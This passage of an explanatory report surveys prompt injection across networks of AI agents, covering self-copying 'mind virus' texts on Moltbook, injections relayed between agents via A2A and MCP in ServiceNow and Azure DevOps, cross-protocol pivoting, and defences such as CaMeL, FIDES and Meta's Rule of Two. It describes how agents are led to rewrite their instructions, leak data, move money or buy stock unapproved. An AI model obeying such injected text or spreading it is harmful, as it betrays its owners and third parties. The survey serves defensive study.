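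q = (1 − p + pq)^c.

For p = 0.2 and c = 6, the solution is about 0.63, so nearly two-thirds of such outbreaks would die out. The rest would keep growing until they ran short of new agents to infect.

Papadopoulos and colleagues state the same threshold in another form. A virus tends to spread if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the success rate. In their chain, the carriers that used SOUL.md and those that used other files had a combined success rate of about 50%, so a carrier would need to meet just over two new agents. This number may be low because the agents mostly had no work to do and the software had put them in direct contact with the carrier.

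Real networks differ from this model in ways that can make an outbreak more or less likely to spread. Some agents write to thousands of people and others to almost nobody, so a few very busy agents may sustain an outbreak that would die out among typical ones. Colleagues also tend to share contacts, so many copies will reach agents that are already infected or have already refused. The probability *p* varies with the language model and with changes to the text. Contacts' responses are also not independent of each other. An office in which every agent runs on Sonnet 4.6 might refuse every copy, while one that runs on a susceptible model might accept most of them. People may also notice the outbreak and switch agents off.

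Protecting only some of the agents can be enough to stop an injection from spreading. If a share *s* of the agents is immune and contacts are random, R falls from cp to cp(1 − s). An injection that starts with R = 2 would then die out once more than half the agents were immune, even if the others remained as vulnerable as before.

### Looking for an outbreak

Moltbook is an obvious place for a real outbreak because many agents there read each other's posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts dated up to 18 March 2026. They removed about half, which mentioned a token promoted in a spam campaign, then used keywords and a language model to look for attempts to start something like a mind virus. They found about 2,000 posts that made such attempts, from about 400 authors.

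In nearly every case, one account or a handful wrote most of the related posts. The most prominent attempt asked agents to post in a particular forum, save that rule in memory and add the invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts, posting at regular intervals, produced most of the traffic. Some other agents followed the instructions, but activity stopped soon after those seven accounts stopped posting. The message infected agents that read the original posts, but it did not spread from those agents to others.

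A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. Its followers could run an installation command that replaced their SOUL.md with a version containing its teachings. But other agents wrote fewer than ten posts with the command. Some of the activity may also have come from human owners, since the religion had become popular with people too.

None of this evidence includes a confirmed outbreak of a self-replicating injection among agents in everyday use. The Moltbook search found only failed attempts, OpenAI observed no effects outside its simulations, and Måløy's worm was a demonstration. However, the Moltbook data cover one public site over a few weeks, and the search relied on fairly explicit language. It would not reveal an injection passing unnoticed between private mailboxes or company documents.

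### A warning in the system prompt

The simplest defence that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried was also the most effective. They added a short paragraph to SOUL.md explaining that some agents carry ideas designed to spread, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of such an idea. In the main tests, this stopped the action viruses completely.

They then tried to evolve viruses that could get past the warning. After 15 rounds and more than 150 variants, none had spread beyond one hop. Most failed to work on even the first agent they reached. A few agents carried out the requested action but refused to pass the text on. Only one variant of the cryptocurrency virus infected a new agent. It succeeded about 5% of the time and described the copying in much vaguer terms.

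The warning works well because it targets instructions to copy the text, which are hard for an attacker to leave out. A virus that states them explicitly is easy to recognise, while one that only hints at them tends to die out because the agents carrying it don't pass it on. A filter for suspicious vocabulary would be unreliable. The evolved texts often mentioned resonance, protocols and the persistence of consciousness, but new texts that had gone through no selection did so about as often, because these themes mostly reflected the tendencies of the model that wrote them. Removing these themes made the harmful ideologies less contagious on average but had little consistent effect on the action viruses.

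The warning may not be enough on its own. The test against evolving viruses used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.5 wrote the variants. Kimi had earlier failed to find a version of the file-deleting virus that spread on Haiku, but Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once the researchers had got around its refusal to help. An attacker trained for the purpose, such as GPT-Red, might therefore find variants that Kimi missed. Papadopoulos and colleagues also suggest that a virus could include a jailbreak that makes the agent disregard its system prompt.

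The warning also works only if the agent notices that it is being asked to pass something on. It would not stop a mail program from quoting the original message automatically. An agent that mistook hidden text in a Word document for part of its user's request might not recognise it as a message from another agent. An agent that followed the warning too literally could refuse to forward a genuine security notice. The experiment measured how far viruses spread, but not how often the warning interfered with legitimate work.

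In many meetings, the agent with the warning persuaded the infected one to remove the virus from its SOUL.md, so the immunity spread as well. This is useful, but it happened because an agent let an unfamiliar agent persuade it to rewrite its own instructions, and an attacker could exploit that by presenting a virus as the cure.

### A limited risk that could grow

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. Writing one takes a lot of work, and it may fail on other models or be stopped by a brief warning. Training that makes models resist jailbreaks also makes harmful viruses less likely to spread. Attackers often don't need replication anyway. In current coding teams, taking over one agent gives access to the machine they all share. On a site like Moltbook, where any post can reach any agent, ordinary spam is simpler. An attacker may even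 be able to reach an agent with greater privileges without replication, if the first agent can ask it for help.

The argument about effort applies best to persuasion. Måløy's hidden text did not have to convert anyone to a cause, and it still worked after months of attempts to fix the product. Replication is also more useful in his case, because an attacker can't send a document directly to every company that might eventually receive a copy. So hidden instructions that are copied between ordinary files look like the more immediate problem, although nobody has measured how often this would happen in real offices.

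The case for limited risk could weaken as companies connect more specialised agents. An agent that approves payments might accept messages only from other agents inside the company, so an outside attacker would need an injection that can spread through several of them. Each additional connection raises *c*, and an injection stored in a memory file has more time to reach another agent. An attacker can also test an injection against a published warning before releasing it.

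An established infection would be hard to remove. If the owners cleaned half the agents on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, those still infected on Monday night could reinfect the clean ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the owners would have to reset most of the infected agents at once, or make them immune first. If the agents belong to different people and share no administrator, nobody may be able to do that.

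## What happens when one agent trusts another's request

An injection can do damage through a second agent without copying itself. If the agent that reads an attacker's text can delegate tasks, it may ask an agent with more access to carry out the attacker's instructions. The second agent receives the task from an agent it regularly works with and never sees the attacker's text.

Companies build such chains because a single agent with every permission would be a valuable target. They divide the work among specialised agents and give each one only the permissions its job requires. This protects the sensitive permissions only if the agents that hold them can identify which requests to accept.

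### How a customer's sentence becomes a colleague's task

AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) describes Agent-to-Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025. A2A lets agents find each other and hand over work, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that states what it can do, what input it accepts and where to reach it. Another agent reads the card, creates a task and receives status updates as the work progresses. In AI Central's example, a customer-support agent looks up an account through MCP, then uses A2A to pass the case to a billing agent that can issue refunds.

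Suppose that a customer's message to the support agent contains a false note saying that the company has already approved a refund.

| Party | What it may do | What it receives | What it can tell about the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Write to support | – | – |
| Support agent | Read messages, look up accounts, create tasks for billing | The customer's message | The text came from a customer |
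| Billing agent | Look up payments, issue refunds | A task to refund the order, with "approval on file" | The task came from the support agent |
| Payments service | Move money | A refund request with the billing agent's credential | The request came from the billing agent |

The request's origin is lost when the support agent passes a task to the billing agent. The support agent's context window still holds the customer's message, with a label recording how it arrived. But the task is new text written by the support agent, so it doesn't carry the label and may not include the customer's wording. Under A2A, agents share only the context the recipient needs and keep their memory and internal state private. This limits leaks, but it can also withhold information that would have made the billing agent suspicious.

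Since version 0.3, A2A has supported signed Agent Cards, which help an agent authenticate the agents it works with. Authentication would not help here, because the support agent is genuine.

Handing a request to another agent can raise the rank of the attacker's text. The instruction hierarchy puts tool output below user messages and has no separate rank for messages from other agents. When the support agent fetches the customer's message with a tool, the text has the lowest rank. If the billing agent's scaffold then delivers the restated request as a user message, a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly has more reason to obey it than the original.

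Let Pᵢ be the set of actions that agent i may take. If every agent in a chain of n accepts tasks from the one before it, an attacker who supplies text at the start can reach as much as

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ.

Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, misused its own permission, but the support agent has no permission to issue refunds. An audit of that agent alone would therefore find nothing wrong with its access. The company has to audit what the agent can ask other agents to do as well as what it can do itself.

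The agent that does the work can also send instructions back to the agent that requested it. PECB Insights describes a demonstration in which a malicious remote agent got a financial assistant to reveal its system configuration, its tool descriptions and earlier conversations with users. In another scenario, it got the assistant to buy stock without the user's approval. The remote agent remembered the conversation and adapted its messages over several turns, and the user saw none of these messages.

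### Tests of relayed requests

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested whole chains of agents in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. In their systems, an agent or program called an orchestrator assigned work to agents that read web pages or files and agents that ran code. They planted hostile text where the reading agents would find it. With GPT-4o as the model, text on web pages led the system to run the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time. The attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection and refused harmful actions, so testing each agent separately would have given false reassurance.

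That experiment does not isolate the effect of trust between agents, because a chain also gives the attacker more agents to deceive. Lupinacci and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, came closer to isolating it. They tried three ways of getting models with computer access to install and run malware: a direct injection, instructions hidden in retrieved documents, and a request from another agent. The first version of their paper covered 17 models and a revised version covered 18. The table shows the share of models that each route compromised.

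| Route | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Instructions in retrieved documents | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Request from another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

In both versions, some models that resisted the other routes ran the same malware when another agent asked them to. But in the revised version, requests from another agent succeeded against only one more model out of 18 than direct injection did, a difference of less than 6 percentage points, down from 41. The revised figures are good evidence that agents will carry out another agent's harmful request, but much weaker evidence that they do so more readily than they follow a direct injection. The figures also count models rather than attempts, so they don't show how often any one model complies.

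Habdank's life-support experiment gives weak evidence about 2026 models. GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed the attacker more often on the peer channel than on the unverified one, but the difference could easily be chance, and Grok 4.7 never obeyed on the peer channel. Models may therefore differ as much in their trust of peer agents as in their resistance to injection. A proper test would send the same request to the same current model by both routes.

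The relay can help an attacker even if it often fails. Let d be the chance that the privileged agent obeys the attacker's text directly, a the chance that another agent turns the text into a task, and r the chance that the privileged agent accepts the task. The relay is the better route when

a × r > d.

Suppose d is 5%, a is 20% and r is 60%. The relay then succeeds 12% of the time, more than twice as often as the direct attack, even though the agent at the entrance ignores four attempts in five. In many companies d is zero because outsiders cannot write to the agent that moves money, so a relay that works at all improves the attacker's chances.

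### A support ticket that recruits a stronger agent

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported this kind of attack on Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for support tickets and other internal work. By default, ServiceNow put the agents in one team and let them discover each other, so that an agent that couldn't finish a job could pass it to another that was able to.

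Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, planted instructions in the text of a ServiceNow record. When a user with greater access asked a harmless agent to work on the record, the agent followed the instructions and recruited a more powerful agent, which could read or change other records and email their contents out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on at the time.

The attacker gained access because the recruited agent had tools that the harmless one lacked, and because the agents worked with the rights of the user who had started the conversation, not those of the person who had written the record. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation, which left customers to change their own settings. AppOmni advised them to require human supervision of powerful agents, put agents with different duties in separate teams,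 and watch for unusual behaviour.

A single agent can cause much the same harm, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) shows. In Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing software projects, a contributor to one project can propose a change and hide a comment in its description. The web page does not display the comment, but the MCP server passes it to the reviewer's agent. In a test by Manifold Security, the comment led the agent to start an automated job in another project, read a confidential page there and post the page where the contributor could read it. The reviewer's permissions covered every step. The test worked with two coding agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code, but only with approval prompts switched off.

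Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The server applied it to wiki pages and build logs but not to these descriptions, which The Hacker News found were still unmarked on 21 July. Marking them would give the reviewer's agent some warning. In the ServiceNow attack, a marker could warn only the agent that opened the record, unless the software copied the marker into the recruited agent's task.

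### Attacks that cross from one protocol to another

The independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, gives the name "protocol pivoting" to attacks that move between different agent protocols. His June draft sets out four steps:

1. An injected instruction enters the text that an agent is processing.
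2. The agent calls an MCP tool that can reach a service inside the company.
3. The agent delegates a task through A2A, and the agent that receives it extends the same trust to the task as to the sender.
4. The receiving agent negotiates with an outside service under the sender's identity.

A defence that examines only MCP traffic or only A2A traffic may detect nothing wrong in the part of the sequence it covers. The draft describes this as an area for further analysis and reports no test of the full sequence.

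Mohiuddin has much firmer evidence about step 2, where the weakness is usually server-side request forgery. An MCP server accepts a web address from an agent and fetches it without checking where it leads. Because the server is inside the company's network, whoever controls the agent can make the server contact machines that outsiders cannot reach, including services that issue cloud credentials. Checking the address once is not enough, because a permitted site may redirect the server to an internal machine. An attacker can also use DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a public address when the server checks it and an internal one when the server connects.

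In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed flaws of this type after hearing from Mohiuddin. In *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, Antipov (2026) reports a different flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7.

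| Organisation | Flaw | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its database toolbox followed redirects without checking the target | 8.0 (high) | Version 1.5.0 guards against DNS rebinding and checks address ranges |
| JPMorgan Chase | One tool checked web addresses against a list, but a related tool fetched any address | Medium, according to Mohiuddin | The bank deployed a fix |
| Weaviate | Its Google module accepted unsuitable server addresses | – | The module accepts only Google's own service addresses |
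| Rapid7 | Its export tool let a caller insert text into a database query | 2.7 | Rapid7 fixed it in September |

According to Stanciuc, Mohiuddin also said that five US federal MCP servers still had open findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

The score of 8.0 reflects a serious fault in one server and is of little use for judging the risks of delegation. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) shows that Google assigned the score, and that NIST had made no assessment of its own when it published the record on 30 July. Google rated the potential loss of confidentiality and integrity in the toolbox as high. It recorded no reported exploitation and no effect on other systems, though such effects are what make a pivoting attack important. Google could repair the fault without changing how any agent treats other agents.

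Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, and he sees the fixes as confirmation. They do show that the mistake is widespread. JPMorgan even introduced it into a component copied from an Amazon project that had never fetched the caller's address. But because he went looking for servers with the flaw, we can't use his list to estimate what proportion have it.

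Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec thinks protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. He is right that the attack begins with an injection. If the agent that reads the hostile text ignores it, none of the later steps happens, so better resistance to injection would protect the whole chain.

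The new name is still useful if it draws attention to the receiving agent. That agent gets a well-formed request from a legitimate agent, so a filter that looks for injected text may find none. The receiving agent needs a rule about what other agents may request. Companies would need that rule even without attackers, because the requesting agent may also make mistakes. Mohiuddin has not yet shown that an attack is more likely to succeed when it crosses between protocols than when agents delegate within a single protocol.

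### Violations that no single agent can see

A chain of agents can also break a company's rules even when nobody attacks it and each agent acts sensibly on what it knows. Wu and Gong call this a context-fragmented violation in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026).

In one example, a research department is working on a secret project called Titan. Its agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a fault in the Titan module. This entry is harmless inside the company, but only the research department's records show that the name is confidential. The marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and mentions the improvement in an email to them.

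Let Gᵢ be the facts available to agent i, and G the facts available to all the agents together. A sequence of actions S is a context-fragmented violation if two conditions hold:

- Verify(a, Gᵢ) = allow, for every action a in S and the agent i that takes it;
- Verify(S, G) = block.

A better model in the marketing department would not solve this. Two companies could be identical except that Titan is secret in one and public in the other. If the marketing agent has the same facts in both, any rule that uses only those facts must give the same answer in both, which will be wrong in one of them. The agent could refuse to mention any project, but then it couldn't do its job.

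Rewriting makes the problem worse. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" may become "resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "improved login security". A filter that searches for the word "Titan" would miss the last version. Wu and Gong call this semantic laundering. The support agent did the same to the customer's false approval, although the label missing in that case was for who had made the request rather than who may read a fact.

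The proposed defence, Distributed Sentinel, attaches the restriction to the source of the information instead of its wording. A small program called a sidecar runs beside each agent and intercepts its messages and tool calls. When the research agent's log leaves the department, the sidecar adds a signed token with a pointer to the source record, a set of security labels and a constraint such as "not for an external audience". The marketing agent's sidecar carries the token over to whatever that agent writes from the log. Before the email goes out, the marketing agent's sidecar queries the research department's sidecar to check whether sending it would break a rule. The reply is only true or false, so marketing never gets access to the research records.

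A text with several sources inherits all their restrictions. This prevents laundering as long as the sidecars record every source, but restrictions accumulate. Suppose 5% of documents carry a restriction and an agent draws on 20 independent documents for a report. The chance that the report inherits at least one restriction is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even if nothing sensitive remains in the text. The method also cannot enforce rules that people know but have not recorded, as Wu and Gong acknowledge.

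They tested it on 200 invented scenarios, of which 160 contained a violation and 40 were legitimate. The violations ranged from sending personnel data to outside storage to combining harmless fragments until they revealed a secret. The average chain had 2.4 steps. The results use the F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of violations caught, FP the number of legitimate cases blocked and FN the number of violations missed.

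| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Distributed Sentinel | 0.95 |
| Filtering by a prompted language model | 0.85 |
| Fixed rules for preventing data loss | 0.65 |
| Distributed Sentinel without its tokens | 0.53 |

These scores are inflated because four-fifths of the scenarios are violations. Over the full set, a program that blocked everything would catch all 160 violations and wrongly stop all 40 legitimate cases, for an F1 of 320/360, or 0.89, which is higher than either rival method's score. A score of 0.95 is a real improvement on that, but a system could reach it by catching every violation while stopping about 17 of the 40 legitimate cases. In an ordinary office, where nearly all messages are legitimate, that rate of false alarms would make the system unusable. The large drop without the tokens is more persuasive, since it suggests that tracking sources accounts for most of the method's performance.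 Speed should not be an obstacle, as each check took 106 milliseconds.

Wu and Gong also ran eight language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as agents in simulated workflows where each agent knew only its own department's facts. The models committed violations in 14% to 98% of cases, and more often when data crossed between departments. The high rates fit the argument that agents cannot obey rules they don't know, but the low rates need another explanation. Models that rarely broke the rules may have found clues in the scenario, or they may also have withheld a lot of harmless information.

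### When agents teach and warn each other

Trust between agents also has benefits. In the ninth case study in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, Doug taught Mira to download research papers. Shapira and colleagues report that their agents often got stuck during setup and needed people to install missing software, so a method one agent had already worked out could save another a lot of trouble. The two agents also had the same owner and ran on the same model, so what suited one would probably suit the other.

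Mira could check this lesson by trying to download the paper, but a successful download would not prove that the method was safe. A lesson that worked could still include an untrustworthy program or a way round an inconvenient restriction. In July 2026, unsafe practices also spread without an outside attacker among the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In the sixteenth case study, Doug's warning about Natalie's file requests made Mira more cautious too, and Mira asked Andy which of them was right. Doug's suspicion was justified, because Natalie was a tester invited to look for weaknesses.

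Doug could easily have been wrong, though. It had also treated Aditya's request for a meeting with Andy as suspicious, and plenty of honest people ask for meetings or want files moved. Suppose an agent deals with 1,000 people, 20 of them hostile, and warns its colleagues about 90% of the hostile people and 5% of the others. It will warn them about 18 attackers and 49 innocent people, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings will be false. Because the agent shares its suspicions, those 49 people may have trouble with every agent in the company instead of just one.

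Repeating the warning does not make it more reliable. If Mira repeated Doug's suspicion to a third agent, that agent would have two messages but only one piece of evidence, Doug's original observation. Doug and Mira made a similar mistake when each took the other's agreement as confirmation of Andy's identity.

A warning is most useful when the recipient can check it and the response is easy to reverse. For example, Doug could send Mira the account's user ID and the exact request so that Mira could compare them with its own messages. Asking Andy was a good response because it took a few minutes of his time and would have done Natalie little harm if she had been innocent. Refusing indefinitely to deal with her, or telling other agents to do the same, would need much better evidence.

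Attackers can also send false warnings. The false emergency that Natalie gave Ash and Gabriele's email about a "fake Andy" were both accusations presented as warnings. Doug and Mira rejected Gabriele's email partly because it came from an unfamiliar address. Nobody tested whether Mira would have believed the same story from Doug. If it would have, an attacker who convinced Doug could turn Mira against its own owner.

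## Restrictions that hold when the model is deceived

Doug and Mira had to judge each warning from the text in their context windows. Shapira and colleagues argue that no agent can do this reliably, because instructions and data reach the model as tokens in the same sequence. They call prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug" and expect it to remain even if developers add an authentication layer.

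A model alone cannot guarantee who wrote its instructions. An attacker can write any sentence that an owner can, and training only makes the model likely to respect the labels on a text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful practice that creates no hard security boundary. Adversarial training and warning prompts likewise make the model less likely to obey an attacker but do not rule it out.

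It may still be possible to secure the system around the model. An ordinary computer also keeps programs and data in one memory, and attackers have exploited this by supplying data that the processor runs as a program. Operating systems now mark areas of memory as either writable or executable, and the processor will not run anything from a writable area, regardless of what the data means.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares prompt injection to this problem and describes it as harder, because a context window has no such barrier. It recommends enforcing restrictions outside the model, with software that records where data came from and checks tool calls against a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separation inside the window as an open research problem that may have no solution.

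Software outside the model can limit what the agent can do after the model has obeyed an injection, without having to recognise the injection. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it can do at a user's request.

Suppose an owner asks a mail agent to read a shared project plan and email a summary to a colleague, Lena. Anyone with the link can edit the plan, and a stranger has added instructions to forward the owner's private messages and pass the plan on. Without restrictions, the attack works like this:

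1. The agent opens the plan, and the stranger's text enters its context window.
2. The model treats the text as instructions.
3. The agent searches the mailbox and forwards private messages to the stranger.
4. The agent emails the plan to the owner's other contacts, whose own agents may read it.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, divides the work between two language models. Girrens and Wang (2026) describe this division in *SPA*.

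1. A privileged model receives the owner's request but not the document. It writes a short program: open the plan, summarise it, and email the summary to Lena.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It opens the plan and attaches a record to the text of where it came from and who may receive it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns a summary.
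4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the records for the address and the summary against a policy for the mail tool.

The stranger's text reaches only the quarantined model. That model can't search the mailbox or write to other contacts, because the program contains no such steps and the model's output can't add any. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control flow integrity, meaning that only the planner determines which tool calls run, in what order and under what conditions.

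The stranger can still influence the summary. The injected text might make the quarantined model leave out a deadline or copy the injection into the summary. In the second case, Lena would receive the injection, and her agent might obey it if she had no similar protection in place. A fixed plan stops the theft and the mass mailing, but one copy of the injection can still reach Lena in the email that the owner requested.

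An attacker may not need to inject instructions. If the owner asks the agent to email the project lead named in the plan, the attacker can replace the lead's address. The agent would then follow the correct steps but email the wrong person. CaMeL's records allow a policy that accepts addresses only from trusted sources, but this would block the owner's legitimate request as well as the attack. Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

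The design also assumes that the request comes from the owner, so Aditya's request for a list of emails would have produced a valid plan. CaMeL also cannot handle a request such as "do the tasks assigned to me in the project plan", because the privileged model would have to read that document to know which steps to write.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a precise standard for judging an agent's defence against prompt injection. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A false deadline in a project plan that both agents read would mislead both, so it would not count as a failure of the defence.

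Developers of competing defences have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Even if the attacks were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. When no attack was present, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL took 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 seconds for an undefended agent. ToolFence took 10.3 seconds because it checks most calls by fixed rules.

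*CapLite* (2026) compares five defences on small language models. CapLite does not rely on the model to write any security rules.

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Token cost relative to CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 40.6% | 676 | 3.7 |
| IPIGuard | 35.7% | 435 | 3.5 |
| DRIFT | 34.9% | 214 | 1.6 |
| CapLite | 29.0% | 0 | 1 |
| CaMeL | About the same as CapLite | 20 of 13,935 | 5.5 |

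Each of these papers presents its own system as the better choice, and the comparisons required adapting CaMeL somewhat. In each, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks but fails at most of the tasks. A more capable planner might complete more tasks, but it still could not write steps that depend on text it is not allowed to see.

Foerster and colleagues extended the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan in advance for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo, and covered events such as a cookie banner blocking the page. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models without the restriction.

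Attackers could also exploit those branches, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one test, they put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent followed its prepared step for closing a banner and clicked through to the attacker's site. Policies offer little help because the same click may close a banner or delete a file.

### Labelling information and blocking forbidden flows

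FIDES, a design from Microsoft, allows the agent to choose its next step as it goes along but restricts which information can influence an action or leave the system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who could read both may read it:

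readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Before each tool call, ordinary code can apply two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the choice of that action.
- The agent may send data only if recipients ⊆ readers(data), which means that every recipient is on the list of permitted readers.

Only the owner and the doctor may read a private message between them. The second rule stops the agent from forwarding it to the stranger, even if the model is completely deceived. The first rule stops the agent from mailing the plan to other contacts, because the stranger's text prompted that action.

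The second rule also catches leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures. A reply based on both emails may go only to people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

Applied simply, the first rule would also block the owner's request, because the project plan is untrusted and the agent could no longer email Lena after reading it. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can ask a quarantined model to summarise the text into a second variable, then tell the mail tool to send that variable to Lena. As with CaMeL, the summary may still be false or contain a copy of the injection.

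Sometimes the planner needs information from the document to choose an action, such as whether the plan asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which carries one bit of information. A choice from k options carries at most log₂ k bits. An attacker can still make the model answer wrongly, perhaps causing an unwanted meeting, but one bit is too little to contain a new instruction. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the FIDES evaluation did not restrict answers in this way.

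The confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent sends, but not what someone might infer from its behaviour. If the agent emails Lena only when the mailbox contains a message from a hospital, she can infer from receiving an email that such a message exists. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule against all such inferences would block too much ordinary work.

The table gives results from tests of FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It shows the number of successful injections, excluding cases the researchers considered harmless or wrongly scored, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

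| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks alone were enough to stop the attacks. The variables helped FIDES complete more tasks, an average of 50% across the four settings, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent with the same checks. Without any protection, the average was 84%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage of FIDES over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

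The zeros depend on favourable labelling. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to label its data before it knows where attacks will come from. They also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer, so the zeros don't mean that every summary was accurate.

FIDES blocked many ordinary banking requests, such as reading a file and making the payment it describes. In the banking and Slack settings, more than 40% of tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read. The agent can do some of these tasks with restricted answers or from trusted data alone, but if it freely follows a document, anyone who can edit that document can influence what it does.

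Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats that tool's output as trusted and public, which could let the stranger's document through. Once untrusted text enters the context window, the whole run remains untrusted unless the developer removes that text, so the software may block later work that has nothing to do with the document.

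Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and to GitHub's MCP server. The server labels files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. This is convenient but risky, because a company may copy outside code into a private repository. A README like the one planted in the geopy library would then be labelled as trusted.

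### Limiting combinations of powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) requires no new planner. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it allows an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval. The mail agent in the example has all three, so its owner would have to restrict one of them.

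Without A, the agent opens only documents from trusted authors. This prevents the whole attack unless someone has taken over a trusted author's account, but the owner can't use the agent to read a plan that anyone can edit. Without B, the agent reads the plan in a session with no access to the mailbox, so it has no private messages to forward. It can still send the plan to any address it knows.

To restrict C, the owner can require approval for each email or let the agent write only to trusted recipients. The second option stops the agent from forwarding messages to the stranger, but the agent can still send the plan to trusted contacts, who are the people most likely to open it. The rule mainly defends against theft and other serious harm, and some ways of satisfying it do little to prevent an injection from spreading.

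The rule applies to a single session, and Meta says a new session starts with a fresh context window. But a memory file can carry the stranger's text into the next session, so the agent has property A even if it opens no new documents. The same problem arises when agents delegate. A support agent that reads outside messages and a billing agent that moves money may each satisfy the rule but together have all three properties.

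Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents instead of testing it against attacks, so its effect is unknown. Meta also warns that an agent that satisfies the rule may still give false answers or make mistakes, and that users may confirm a warning blindly. Microsoft's GitHub prototype uses software to enforce a similar restriction, which stops an agent that has read both untrusted and private material from posting to a public channel. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, is not interrupted.

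### Fewer permissions, sealed environments and actions that can be undone

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its current task needs. In the example, the agent needs to read one document and send one email to Lena. Permissions this narrow would stop both the theft and the mass mailing, but they would also stop the agent from answering a follow-up question from another colleague. They are also hard to write in advance for a vague task such as answering the overnight mail.

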